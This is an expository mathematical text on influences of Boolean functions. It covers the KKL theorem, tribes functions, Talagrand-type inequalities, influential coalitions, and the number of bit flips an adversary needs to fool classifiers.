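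Kahn and colleagues used the same idea, but they argued by contradiction and let the amount of noise vary. A sharp cutoff between small and large sets is hard to handle, so they replaced it with the noise operator's factors, which shrink gradually as sets grow. In Linial's lecture the argument splits into two cases. If at least a tenth of the weight is on sets of $(\log_2n)/10$ or more features, then even the average influence is of order log n / n. Otherwise, some variable has influence of order at least $n^{-33/40}$, which is much larger than log n / n for large $n$.

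### The tribes function

Ben-Or and Linial's tribes function shows that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. The function splits the features into disjoint blocks and outputs +1 if at least one block consists entirely of +1s. With $k$ features per block, it needs about $2^k\ln2$ blocks to be balanced.

With $k=10$ this means 710 blocks and $n=7{,}100$. A block is all +1 with probability 1/1,024, so the output is −1 with probability $(1023/1024)^{710}=0.4997$. A feature is pivotal when the other nine features in its block are +1 and no other block is all +1. Its influence is

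$$2^{-9}\left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^{709}\approx0.00098.$$

In general the influence is about $2^{-k}$, and since $n\approx k\,2^k\ln2$, this equals $(k\ln2)/n$, which approaches (log n)/n as the blocks grow.

| Function | Largest influence | Total influence | Inputs on which some single flip changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable | 1 | 1 | all |
| Majority of 7,101 | 0.0095 | 67 | 1.9% |
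| Tribes, 710 blocks of 10 | 0.00098 | 6.9 | 85% |

Each feature of the tribes function has about a tenth of the influence it would have in a majority, and about seven times 1/n (0.00014). In the last column, however, the tribes function has the larger value. When the output is +1, usually only one block is all +1s, and flipping any of its ten features changes the output. When the output is −1, there is nearly always a block with nine +1s, and flipping its one −1 changes the output. Every feature can therefore have low influence even when almost every input is one flip from the other class.

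The constant 0.11 is loose. For an exactly balanced function, Jensen's inequality can replace the step that splits small sets from large ones, which gives $M\ge9/(I^2\,9^I)$. Together with $I\le nM$, this guarantees a variable with influence at least 0.00047 when $n=7{,}100$, so at this size no balanced function can have a largest influence much below half that of tribes. Non-monotone functions cannot do better than monotone ones, since Ben-Or and Linial had shown that for any Boolean function there is a monotone one with the same balance and no larger influences.

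### Talagrand's inequality

The theorem treats all variables alike, through the largest influence. Michel Talagrand's 1994 inequality gives each variable its own logarithm. As Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature*, state it, there is a universal constant $C>0$ with

$$\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]}{1+\log(1/\mathrm{Inf}_i[f])}\;\ge\;C\,\mathrm{Var}[f].$$

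A variable with influence 1 counts in full, and one with influence 0.001 counts for about an eighth of its influence. If no influence exceeds $M$, the left-hand side is at most $nM/(1+\log(1/M))$, and the bound of order $(\log n)/n$ follows. The sum is 1 for a single variable and 0.87 for the tribes function with 710 blocks, so the inequality is close to tight for two very different functions. The sum is much larger, 11.9, for the majority function on 7,101 variables.

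In his proof, de Wolf divides each squared coefficient by the size of its set and, for each feature $i$, adds up the results over the sets that contain $i$. A set of size $k$ appears in $k$ of these sums, divided by $k$ each time, so the sums add up to the variance. He then uses hypercontractivity to bound each feature's sum, with a cutoff between small and large sets that depends on that feature's influence. For outputs of ±1, his constants give $\mathrm{Var}[f]\le15\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]/\log_2(1/\mathrm{Inf}_i[f])$, provided no influence is exactly 0 or 1.

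### Low total influence means few important variables

If a balanced function has total influence 3, the theorem's proof shows that its largest influence is at least $9\cdot81^{-3}$, or about 0.00002, however many features it has. In 1998 Friedgut proved a much stronger result, known as Friedgut's junta theorem. For every $\varepsilon>0$, a Boolean function with total influence $I$ agrees, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with a function of at most $2^{CI/\varepsilon}$ variables, where $C$ is a universal constant. Functions of few variables are called juntas.

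Friedgut started from the geometric fact that, among sets containing half of the cube's corners, the ones with the fewest edges leaving them are the half-cubes, each defined by a single variable. He asked what a set looks like if it has, say, five times as many edges leaving it as a half-cube.

The proof reuses the inequality for derivatives. Let $k=2I/\varepsilon$ and keep the variables whose influence is at least some threshold $\delta$, of which there are at most $I/\delta$. Discard from the Fourier expansion every set that includes a variable below the threshold. The discarded sets with more than $k$ variables have total weight at most $I/k=\varepsilon/2$. For each variable $i$ below the threshold, the sets of at most $k$ variables that contain $i$ have total weight at most $3^{k-1}\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}$, and summing over all such $i$ gives at most $3^{k-1}\sqrt\delta\,I$. Choosing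 $\delta=9^{1-k}/k^2$ makes this bound $\varepsilon/2$ as well. The remaining expansion depends only on the kept variables, and its sign is a Boolean function that differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

The argument needs hypercontractivity because no simpler tool rules out a large joint contribution from the discarded variables. Each has little influence, but there may be millions of them.

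With $I=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, however, this argument allows about $5\times10^{40}$ kept variables, far more features than any real classifier has, so the bound is of no practical use. A better proof can improve the constants but can't remove the exponential. De Wolf shows this with the address function, which uses $m$ of its features as the binary address of one of $2^m$ other features and outputs that feature's value. With $m=10$ it has 1,034 features. Each address bit has influence 1/2 and each data bit 1/1,024, so the total influence is only 6. But a function that ignores a data bit is wrong half the time when the address selects that bit, so 90% agreement requires at least 820 of the 1,024 data bits. A classifier that works like a lookup table can therefore have low average sensitivity and still depend on most of its features.

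### Eldan and Gross's inequality

Kahn, Kalai and Linial's lower bound on the largest influence is tight up to a constant factor for the tribes function. For majority, it is too low by a factor of $\sqrt n/\log n$, according to *High-Order Talagrand and Eldan–Gross Inequalities via Besov-Type Variance Functionals* (2026).

A different measure of the boundary works better for majority. Total influence is the average of $s(x)$, the number of pivotal features on input $x$. Talagrand averaged $\sqrt{s(x)}$ instead. The square root reduces the importance of the few inputs on which thousands of features are pivotal at once. In 1993 he proved that

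$$\mathbb E\big[\sqrt{s(x)}\big]\;\ge\;C\,\mathrm{Var}[f]\,\sqrt{\log\big(e/\mathrm{Var}[f]\big)},$$

which is of the right order for majority but not for tribes. He then asked for one inequality that would cover both. Ronen Eldan and Renan Gross found it. With $Q=\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^2$ as before,

$$\mathbb E\big[\sqrt{s(x)}\big]\;\ge\;C\,\mathrm{Var}[f]\,\sqrt{\log\left(2+\frac eQ\right)}.$$

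For the three functions in the previous table, the two sides come out as follows, leaving out the constant $C$.

| Function | Average of $\sqrt{s(x)}$ | $\sqrt{\log(2+e/Q)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single variable | 1 | 1.25 |
| Majority of 7,101 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Tribes, 710 blocks of 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Eldan and Gross's proof follows random paths with stochastic calculus. *Ramon van Handel's Remarks on the Discrete Cube* (Rosenthal, 2020) records a shorter proof that uses noise. If the influences are small, even a small amount of noise, $\rho=e^{-t}$, removes much of the variance, because at most a fraction of roughly $Q^{t/2}$ survives. An amount $t$ of order $1/\log(1/Q)$ is therefore enough to remove half. But noise can change $f$ only near its boundary, and the average change is at most of order $\sqrt t$ times the average of $\sqrt{s(x)}$. The boundary must therefore be large for $f$ to lose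 half its variance at such a small $t$, and solving for the average of $\sqrt{s(x)}$ gives the inequality.

Eldan and Gross's result also implies the 1988 theorem. *Quantum Talagrand-type Inequalities via Variance Decay* (2026) generalizes it to any exponent $p$ between 1 and 2, replacing $\sqrt{s(x)}$ with $s(x)^{p/2}$ on the left and giving the logarithm exponent $p/2$ on the right. At $p=2$ the left-hand side is the total influence, and $Q\le nM^2$, so if every individual influence is small, the total must again be of order $\log n$. Chen and colleagues prove that the 1988 theorem, both of Talagrand's inequalities and a form of Eldan and Gross's result also hold for features that depend weakly on one another.

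### Joint influence

Some features matter only in combination. To measure this, Avishay Tal defined the joint influence of a set $J$ of variables as the weight on all sets that contain the whole of $J$:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_J[f]=\sum_{S\supseteq J}\hat f(S)^2.$$

Joint influence differs from the influence of a coalition, which is large if any member can affect the output. If $f(x)=x_1$, the coalition of features 1 and 2 has influence 1, but their joint influence is 0 because feature 2 doesn't affect the output. In a majority of three, two features have joint influence 1/4, which comes from the term containing the product of all three variables.

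Przybyłowski (2024), in *KKL Theorem for the Influence of a Set of Variables*, proved that for every $d$ from 1 to $n$, each Boolean function has a set $J$ of $d$ variables with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_J[f]\;\ge\;\frac1{10}\,W^{\ge d}[f]\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^d,$$

where $W^{\ge d}[f]$ is the weight on sets of at least $d$ features. For $d=1$ that weight is the variance, and the bound becomes the 1988 theorem with an explicit constant. The factor $W^{\ge d}$ has to be there, since a function such as $x_1$ has no interactions at all.

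For fixed $d$ the bound is tight up to a constant factor, but ordinary tribes do not show this for pairs. In the example with blocks of ten, two features from the same block have a joint influence of about 0.0005, roughly a thousand times that of two features from different blocks. Przybyłowski instead uses functions he calls hypertribes, which he credits to a suggestion by Peter Keevash. Their blocks are larger and overlap in a controlled way, so that no pair has much more joint influence than the others.

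Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved a converse to the result for pairs. If every pair of features has joint influence at most $\alpha(\log n/n)^2$, for a small constant $\alpha$, then $f$ is nearly constant or nearly equal to a single variable or its negation. A balanced classifier that combines evidence from several features must therefore have at least one pair of features with joint influence of order $(\log n/n)^2$ or more.

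## How many features must an adversary control if it chooses them before seeing the input?

Once an adversary has fixed one influential feature, Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem applies again to the function of the remaining features. Kahn and colleagues repeated this step to show that, for every balanced function of n features, an adversary can choose roughly n/log n features before seeing the input and, by controlling them, get the output it wants on nearly all inputs.

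### Fixing one variable after another

Suppose that $f$ is monotone and that the adversary wants the output +1, which $f$ returns with probability $p$. A single variable's influence towards an output is half its ordinary influence, and in a monotone function the adversary gets this gain by fixing $x_i$ at +1:

$$\Pr[f=1\mid x_i=1]=p+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f].$$

The adversary fixes the most influential variable. The variance of $f$ is $4p(1-p)$, so the gain is at least $2c\,p(1-p)(\log n)/n$, where $c$ is the constant in the theorem. This leaves a monotone function of $n-1$ variables, and the adversary can then fix its most influential variable. Having fewer variables doesn't weaken the guarantee, because $(\log m)/m$ increases as the number $m$ of remaining variables falls towards 3.

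If $f$ is balanced to begin with, $p$ never drops below 1/2. Each step then multiplies the failure probability $1-p$ by at most $1-c(\log n)/n$, and after $k$ steps

$$1-p\;\le\;\tfrac12\,e^{-ck(\log n)/n}.$$

To bring the failure probability down to $\varepsilon$, the adversary needs at most

$$k=\frac{n}{c\log n}\,\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

variables, rounded up. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ this is $O(n/\log n)$.

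An adversary who wants −1 fixes variables at −1 instead. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, points out that the union of the two coalitions can force either output. Bun (2022), in *Hypercontractivity Continued*, states the result as an answer to Ben-Or and Linial's question about bribery. Under any monotone voting rule that is not too biased, either candidate can reach a 99% chance of winning by bribing $O(n/\log n)$ voters before the election.

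### Why the target output matters

A coalition of $k$ features wins a majority vote among 10,001 with probability at least 95% when $k \geq 1.645\sqrt{10{,}001-k}$, by the normal approximation. The smallest such $k$ is 164, or 1.6% of the features. The coalition needs the same number of features to force either output, because majority is symmetric between the two.

The tribes function with 710 blocks of ten features outputs +1 whenever any block is all +1s, so an adversary who controls one whole block, ten of the 7,100 features, can force the output to +1 on every input. Controlling nine features from one block would force +1 on only 75% of inputs.

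To get −1 with at least 95% probability, the adversary has to spoil nearly every block. Setting one feature to −1 spoils a block, so controlling a second feature in the same block adds nothing. With $j$ spoiled blocks, the output is −1 with probability $(1023/1024)^{710-j}$, which first reaches 95% when 52 blocks are left unspoiled. The adversary therefore needs 658 features, which is 9.3% of the total and about 66 times as many as it needs for +1.

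The iteration proceeds very differently toward +1 and toward −1. Fixing the first feature at +1 raises the probability of +1 by only 0.0005, but it doubles the influence of the other nine features in its block. Each further feature fixed at +1 in that block therefore adds twice as much as the one before, and the tenth adds 0.25. Fixing a feature at −1 reduces the influence of the other nine to zero, so the adversary has to start again in another block.

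Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2024), in *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I*, give the general form of this asymmetry. In a balanced tribes function, some sets of about $\log_2 n$ variables have large influence towards +1, but a coalition needs on the order of $n/\log n$ variables to have even constant influence towards −1. The coalition corollary is therefore tight, up to a constant factor, for an adversary who cannot choose the target output.

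Small individual influences therefore don't protect a function against small coalitions. Ten features can force +1 in this tribes function, while a majority of 7,101, whose individual influences are about ten times as large, takes 138. If +1 sounds an alarm, an intruder has to compromise 658 sensors to silence it reliably, but a prankster can set it off with ten. Whether that is a good design depends on whether a missed alarm or a false alarm is worse.

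### What the coalition must see

Against a monotone function or a linear classifier, the coalition's best setting is the same for every input. The coalition therefore doesn't need to see the input, and a compromised sensor can report a constant.

For other functions the corollary still holds, but the coalition may have to see the remaining features first. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, write out the argument, which turns any function into a monotone one without making any coalition stronger. They take each variable $i$ in turn and look at every pair of inputs that differ only in $x_i$. If the output is +1 at $x_i=-1$ and −1 at $x_i=+1$, they swap the two outputs, and otherwise they leave them alone. The resulting function is monotone and as balanced as the original.

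A swap can't help a coalition. If the coalition controls variable $i$, it can choose between the same two outputs in a pair before and after the swap. If it doesn't control $i$, then with all the other features outside the coalition fixed, each setting of the coalition's own features produces the target output for neither, one or both values of $x_i$. Sorting preserves that number, but afterward every setting that succeeds for only one value succeeds for the same one. Before the sorting, two settings might have succeeded for different values of $x_i$, and a coalition that saw $x_i$ could have chosen the one that worked.

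The parity of two variables, $f=x_1x_2$, shows the difference. A coalition that controls $x_2$ and sees $x_1$ can force either output. Sorting in the direction of $x_1$ changes the function to $x_1$ alone, so $x_2$ loses all its influence. In the sorted function, the iteration finds the coalition $\{x_1\}$, which can also force either output of the original function, provided that it sees $x_2$ before it moves.

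The reduction therefore carries over which variables are in the coalition, but not the values they should take. So Filmus states the corollary in two versions, one for a briber who sees the whole input and one for fixed values in a monotone function. A version with fixed values can't hold for every function, and parity is a counterexample.

Even a coalition that sees the other features may not be able to find a setting of its own features that works in practice. A coalition of $k$ features has $2^k$ possible settings, and if the function has no helpful structure, it might have to try a large share of them. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (Meka, 2015) describes a coin-flipping game in which the cheaters have unlimited computing power, so this search time does not appear in the theorem.

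### Functions that resist larger coalitions

Kahn and colleagues left open whether much smaller coalitions would always be enough if the adversary could pick the easier output. They thought that $n^c$ features, for some constant $c<1$, might always be enough. The function then known to be most resistant to such an adversary was Ben-Or and Linial's recursive majority. It groups the features in threes, takes the majority of each group, then groups the results in threes, and so on. Controlling two of the three inputs decides each majority, so with eight levels and $3^8=6{,}561$ features, $2^8=256$ well-placed features determine the output. For $n$ features, the number is $n^{0.63}$.

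Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial proved in *The influence of large coalitions* (1993) that, for some nearly balanced functions, a coalition needs at least order $n/(\log n)^2$ variables to have more than a small influence towards either output.

The construction combines many tribes functions and outputs +1 only if all of them do. Each tribes function uses all $n$ features but divides them into blocks differently. Ten features that fill a block in one division are scattered over different blocks in the others, so controlling those ten no longer forces the output to +1. To keep the combined function balanced, each tribes function must return −1 only very rarely, which requires more blocks than usual.

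With 1,000 divisions into blocks of ten, for example, each tribes function needs about 7,450 blocks, so $n=74{,}500$. Each tribes function returns −1 with probability 0.00069, and all 1,000 return +1 at once about half the time. In a majority vote with the same number of features, an adversary controlling 448 of them could get either output with probability 95%. In this function, 448 features can raise the probability of −1 to 66% at most, because they can spoil at most 448 of the 7,450 blocks in each division. They can raise the probability of +1 only to roughly 64%, provided the divisions scatter them well across blocks.

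This also explains the two logarithms. For blocks of size $w$, a coalition starts to matter when it has about $2^w$ members. Each block has about $\log n$ features and each division has about $2^w\log n$ blocks, so $n$ is about $2^w(\log n)^2$, and $2^w$ is about $n/(\log n)^2$. An ordinary tribes function needs only about $2^w$ blocks, so for it $2^w$ is about $n/\log n$.

Ajtai and Linial chose the divisions at random, which proves that a suitable function exists but gives no efficient way to compute one. Meka chose them explicitly and obtained an efficiently computable monotone function with the same resistance, although its outputs are only roughly balanced. Ivanov and Viola (2024), in *Resilient functions*, simplified the construction and made the outputs very nearly balanced. They also proved that every coalition's influence is at most its size times a factor of order $(\log n)^2/n$.

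Some functions resist coalitions of order $n/(\log n)^2$, but no balanced function resists coalitions of order $n/\log n$, and nobody knows which figure is right. Ivanov and Viola call improving on $n/(\log n)^2$ a long-standing open problem. With a million features, the two expressions are about 5,200 and 72,000.

A designer of voting rules or coin-flipping protocols can simply adopt one of these functions, but a classifier also has to agree with the true labels, which gives its designer much less freedom. If the label depends on the total of many weak signals, an accurate classifier has to resemble a majority vote, and an adversary can control it with about $\sqrt n$ features.

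### Near-certain control and rare outputs

Suppose the adversary controls a fixed share $a$ of the features. Putting $k=an$ into the iteration gives a failure probability of at most $\tfrac12 n^{-ca}$, which shrinks only as a power of $n$. In 1989 Benny Chor conjectured that for every balanced function, an adversary with a fixed share can make the failure probability exponentially small in $n$.

Bourgain and colleagues disproved this. Their counterexample is an AND of many random clauses, each of which is an OR of about $C\log_2 n$ features or negated features, for a suitable constant $C$. If a coalition controls slightly less than half the features, at least one clause contains none of them. That clause is false with probability $n^{-C}$, and the output is then −1 whatever the coalition does.

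The counterexample can't be extended to coalitions of much more than half the features. The Sauer–Shelah theorem implies that every exactly balanced function of an even number of features has a coalition of half the features with which an adversary can force the output to +1 on every input, if it sees the other features' values before setting the coalition's.

The counterexample matters only if the adversary needs to be nearly certain of success. To resist every coalition of 40% of 10,000 features, the construction needs more than $10^{14}$ clauses of about 50 features each. Even then, the guaranteed minimum probability that the attack fails is less than $10^{-15}$.

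Gil Kalai's conjecture, also from the late 1980s, concerned functions that rarely return +1. While $p$ is below 1/2, each step of the iteration multiplies it by at least $1+c(\log n)/n$, so a coalition of $an$ features can raise $p$ from about $n^{-ca}$ to 1/2. A further small share of the features then brings $p$ close to 1. Kalai conjectured that a coalition of, say, 10% of the features could bring $p$ close to 1 even if it started as low as $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, for some small enough $\varepsilon$. An AND of $\varepsilon n$ features returns +1 with roughly that probability, and a coalition that controls those features can force +1.

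This conjecture is also false. For every $\varepsilon>0$, Bourgain and colleagues constructed functions that return +1 with probability above $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. On these functions, no coalition holding a fixed share of the variables below one half has influence towards +1 greater than $\exp(-n^{\alpha})$, for some $\alpha>0$. The functions are again ANDs of random clauses, and any such coalition leaves so many clauses untouched that at least one of them is almost always false.

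Functions of $n$ features that return +1 with probability $n^{-C}$ fall between these cases. An example is a detector with 1,000 features that fires on one input in a million. For every $C$, some coalition of slightly less than half the features can raise that probability above 90%. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, proves this. It remains open whether 10% of the features would always be enough to give the adversary even a constant influence. If 10% is not always enough, a check that rarely accepts could be much harder to subvert through a fixed set of features than a balanced classifier.

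### Sensors, data fields and pixels

For a classifier, the corollary describes a fixed-coalition adversary, who controls a set of features chosen before seeing the input. Such an adversary might compromise sensors, supply some of a lender's data fields, or cover fixed positions in a camera's view. No published work seems to have applied the theorem to a trained classifier, so this interpretation rests on the mathematics, not on evidence from deployed systems.

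If a classifier is balanced and its features behave like independent fair bits, the corollary applies regardless of its architecture or training. The corollary also implies a high error rate. Suppose a monotone classifier is perfectly accurate and exactly balanced, and a coalition forces +1 with probability 95%. Every input that was already +1 stays +1, so the 5% of inputs still classified as −1 all come from the −1 class. That class makes up half of all inputs, so the classifier gets 90% of it wrong.

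But the corollary is weak at realistic sizes, because $\log n$ grows slowly and $n/\log n$ leaves out the constant. With the constant 0.11 from the earlier proof, 95% control takes up to $13n/\log n$ features, which is more than $n$ unless $n$ is over 400,000. The version of the proof that uses Jensen's inequality gives a stronger bound, which guarantees that a function of $m$ variables with variance $V$ has a variable with influence at least $yV/m$, where $y$ solves $y^39^y=9m/V$. Running the iteration with this bound gives the fourth column below.

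| Features | $n/(\log n)^2$, as a share | $n/\log n$, as a share | Share guaranteed to give 95% control | Share needed for 95% in a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 14.5% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 10.9% | 33% | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 7.2% | 25% | 0.16% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 4.8% | 17% | 0.005% |

With 1,000 features, the guarantee is hardly better than the one from the Sauer–Shelah theorem, which is half of the features. The true worst case is probably well below the fourth column, but even $n/\log n$ is a large number of features to compromise, such as 118 of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 black-and-white image. A vote-like classifier with many features is far more vulnerable than the guarantee implies, so the last column is a better guide for it.

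The theorem also lets the adversary choose its coalition freely, which real attackers often can't do. A sticker covers only neighbouring pixels, and a burglar can tamper only with sensors within reach. In the tribes function with 7,100 features, 658 well-chosen features give −1 with probability 95%, but 658 random ones do so with probability about 77%. Ten chosen features can always give +1, while 658 random ones succeed with probability about 81%. For a function that copies a single variable, a random coalition of 9% of the features misses that variable, and so has no effect, 91% of the time.

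Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved in September 2026 that when features can take more than two values, such as grey levels, an adversary who controls a vanishing share of them can still force one of the two outputs. However, the adversary may not be able to choose which one.

When the vulnerable features are already known, measuring their influence directly is more useful than applying the theorem. For the supplier who provides three of a lender's forty fields, an auditor can draw the other 37 at random, try all eight settings of the supplier's three, and record whether any produces an approval. About 1,060 draws are enough to estimate the supplier's power to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. If the classifier is monotone, the auditor needs to try only one setting per draw. The auditor can also take the other fields from real applications instead of coin tosses, to measure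 the supplier's power over the inputs the lender actually receives.

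## How many bits must an adversary flip if it sees the input first?

An adversary who sees all $n$ bits of an input before choosing which to flip needs only about $\sqrt n$ flips to cause an error on most inputs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (*Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, 2018) proved this for every classifier with a constant error rate, when the features are independent fair bits. If a classifier with 10,000 features is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs are within 117 flips of one it gets wrong, and 99% are within 234.

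### Three definitions of a successful attack

The classifier's answer on input $x$ is $h(x)$, and the true label is $c(x)$. The adversary changes $x$ into a nearby input $x'$. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in what $h(x')$ is compared with.

- Error region: the attack succeeds if $h(x')\neq c(x')$, so the classifier must be wrong about the new input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) uses the name "exact-in-a-ball" for this definition.
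- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if $h(x')\neq h(x)$. The true label plays no part.
- Corrupted instance: the attack succeeds if $h(x')\neq c(x)$. Here $x'$ is a damaged copy of $x$, and the classifier should still recover the label of the original.

Each definition has two measures. The adversarial risk at $r$ flips is the probability that a random input has a successful attack within Hamming distance $r$. The robustness is the average number of flips an attack needs.

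If the classifier is right about $x$, and small changes never alter the true label, the three definitions agree. People usually assume both about images, where changing a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into something else. Without these assumptions, the definitions can disagree. A constant classifier is immune to prediction-change attacks, even if it is wrong half the time. A perfect classifier is immune to error-region attacks, because it has no errors to reach, but it can still be fragile under the other two definitions. Suppose the true label is the majority of 101 binary features and the classifier computes it exactly. When the count is 51 to 50, flipping one of the 51 changes both the classifier's answer and the true label, so the new answer is still correct.

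### ANDs of features

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of some of the features. Suppose there are 100 features, the true label is the AND of 30 of them, and the classifier has learned the AND of all 100. The classifier is wrong only if the 30 relevant features are all +1 and at least one of the other 70 is −1, which happens on about one input in a billion.

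A random input has about 15 of the 30 relevant features at −1. Flipping those 15 makes the true label +1 while the classifier still outputs −1, so the attack reaches the error region. To change the classifier's prediction, the adversary has to flip every −1 among all 100 features, which takes about 50 flips. Every feature is then +1, and the classifier labels that input correctly.

| Definition | Attack succeeds if | Average flips, classifier uses all 100 features | Average flips, classifier uses the correct 30 |
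|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ | 15 | no attack exists |
| Prediction change | $h(x')\neq h(x)$ | 50 | 15 |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x')\neq c(x)$ | 50 | 15 |

Under two of the three definitions, the wrong classifier is more than three times as robust as the correct one. The general formulas show why. If the classifier's conjunction has $|h|$ features, its prediction-change robustness is exactly $|h|/2+2^{-|h|}$, whatever the true label is. Its corrupted-instance robustness lies between $|h|/4$ and $|h|+1/2$. Its error-region robustness is infinite if $h=c$. Otherwise, it depends on the length of the shorter conjunction and lies between $\min(|h|,|c|)/16$ and $\min(|h|,|c|)+1$.

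The case in the table comes from FIND-S, a learning algorithm that starts with the AND of all the features and deletes any feature that is −1 in a positive training example. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with 100 features and 7,232 random training examples, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They tried 30 sizes of target conjunction, with 500 runs for each size, and attacked 10,000 fresh inputs in each run.

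With targets of 20 features or more, FIND-S almost never saw a positive example, since at most one input in a million is positive. It therefore kept all 100 features and almost never answered +1, which made it appear robust. Its robustness was about 50 flips for every such target under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, and about half the size of the target under the error-region definition.

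A second algorithm, the Swapping Algorithm, searches among conjunctions of at most eight features. For these targets it always returned the shorter conjunction, so the three definitions gave nearly the same result, around four flips. Both algorithms met the 1% error target, but one produced classifiers that were much easier to push into error.

### Why about √n flips are enough

The main bound concerns the error region, the set $E$ of inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree. Let $\mu$ be the probability of $E$, and let $E_r$ be the set of inputs within $r$ flips of $E$. The adversarial risk at $r$ flips is the probability of $E_r$, so the bound depends on how slowly a set can grow when we repeatedly add its neighbours.

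Lawrence Harper answered it in 1966. A Hamming ball of radius $k$ is the set of all inputs within distance $k$ of some centre. Harper's theorem states that, among all sets of a given size, a Hamming ball has the fewest inputs in it or one flip away. (If no ball has exactly the right size, a suitable part of the next layer makes up the difference.)

With three features, for example, a ball of radius 1 contains four of the eight inputs, and adding its neighbours brings the total to seven. But the four inputs with $x_1=-1$ and their neighbours make up all eight. Räty (2018) explains in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* that the theorem extends from one flip to any number because a ball together with its neighbours is also a ball.

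We can therefore compare $E$ with a ball of the same probability around the input whose features are all −1. This ball contains the inputs with at most $k$ features at +1, for some $k$, and $r$ flips enlarge it to those with at most $k+r$. The number of +1s in a random input has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n/2$, and for large $n$ it is close to normally distributed. In terms of the normal distribution function $\Phi$, this gives

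$$k\approx\frac n2+\Phi^{-1}(\mu)\,\frac{\sqrt n}{2},\qquad \Pr[E_r]\;\gtrsim\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{2r}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

To raise the error from $\mu$ to $\mu'$, the adversary needs at most about

$$r=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu')-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{2}\,\sqrt n$$

flips. For $\mu=0.01$, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −2.326. Reaching 50% therefore takes $1.163\sqrt n$ flips and reaching 99% takes $2.326\sqrt n$. Diochnos and colleagues round these up to $1.17\sqrt n$ and $2.34\sqrt n$, and their direct calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 features give nearly the same values. The normal distribution is more than a convenient approximation here, since Jiang and Yehudayoff (2018), in *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes*, describe Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian space.

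With 10,000 features, the number of features at +1 has a standard deviation of 50. A ball with 1% of all inputs contains those with at most about 4,884 features at +1. Allowing 117 flips raises this limit to just over 5,000, so the expanded ball contains half of all inputs. Another 117 flips raise it past 5,116, and the ball then contains 99%. The adversary can therefore move 99% of inputs into the original ball by changing at most 2.34% of the features. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the two stages take about 33 and 66 flips in total, out of 784 pixels.

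Making the classifier more accurate helps little. If the classifier with 10,000 features is wrong on one input in a thousand, 155 flips raise its error rate to 50%. The adversary needs 238 flips if the classifier is wrong on one input in a million, and 300 if it is wrong on one in a billion. A designer who starts from an error rate of 1% has to reduce it to below two in a million to double the number of flips needed.

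### A proof that measures distance

A second proof avoids Harper's theorem and needs no approximation. Let $d(x)$ be the number of flips from $x$ to the nearest error. Flipping one feature changes $d$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality states that such a function of $n$ independent features rarely strays far from its mean $\mathbb E[d]$:

$$\Pr\big[d\le\mathbb E[d]-t\big]\le e^{-2t^2/n},\qquad \Pr\big[d\ge\mathbb E[d]+t\big]\le e^{-2t^2/n}.$$

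Put $t=\mathbb E[d]$ in the first inequality. The distance is 0 exactly on the error region, so the left-hand side is $\mu$, and

$$\mathbb E[d]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}.$$

For an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most $1.52\sqrt n$. By the second inequality, 99% of inputs are within twice that distance, or $3.04\sqrt n$. Diochnos and colleagues use Harper's theorem and a standard tail bound to prove the same $3.04\sqrt n$ for every $n$.

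Concentration of measure is the tendency of most points to lie close to any set that isn't too small. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that it makes every classifier with a constant error rate vulnerable in many other spaces, though with worse constants. The McDiarmid argument, for instance, assumes that the features are independent but not that they are unbiased.

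### Errors that do not form a ball

The figure of 117 flips is an upper bound, and the adversary needs that many only if the errors are arranged in the least convenient way. *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (2018) proves that a set whose neighbourhood is nearly as small as possible is very close to a Hamming ball. A spam filter with an error region of this shape could, for example, fail exactly on emails that contain unusually few of its 10,000 words.

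Other error regions with about the same probability are much easier to reach. A filter that fails whenever seven particular words are all present has an error rate of 0.8%, but no email is more than seven flips from an error, and the average is 3.5. If the errors were a random 1% of all inputs, a typical input would have about 100 of them among its 10,000 immediate neighbours, and a single flip would nearly always be enough to reach one.

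### One coalition or a new choice each time

Harper's theorem also applies to an adversary who wants a particular output. Suppose $f$ is exactly balanced, so half of all inputs have output +1. Then for 95% of all inputs, the adversary can get output +1 by flipping at most about $0.82\sqrt n$ bits, or 83 bits with 10,000 features. The same bound holds for output −1.

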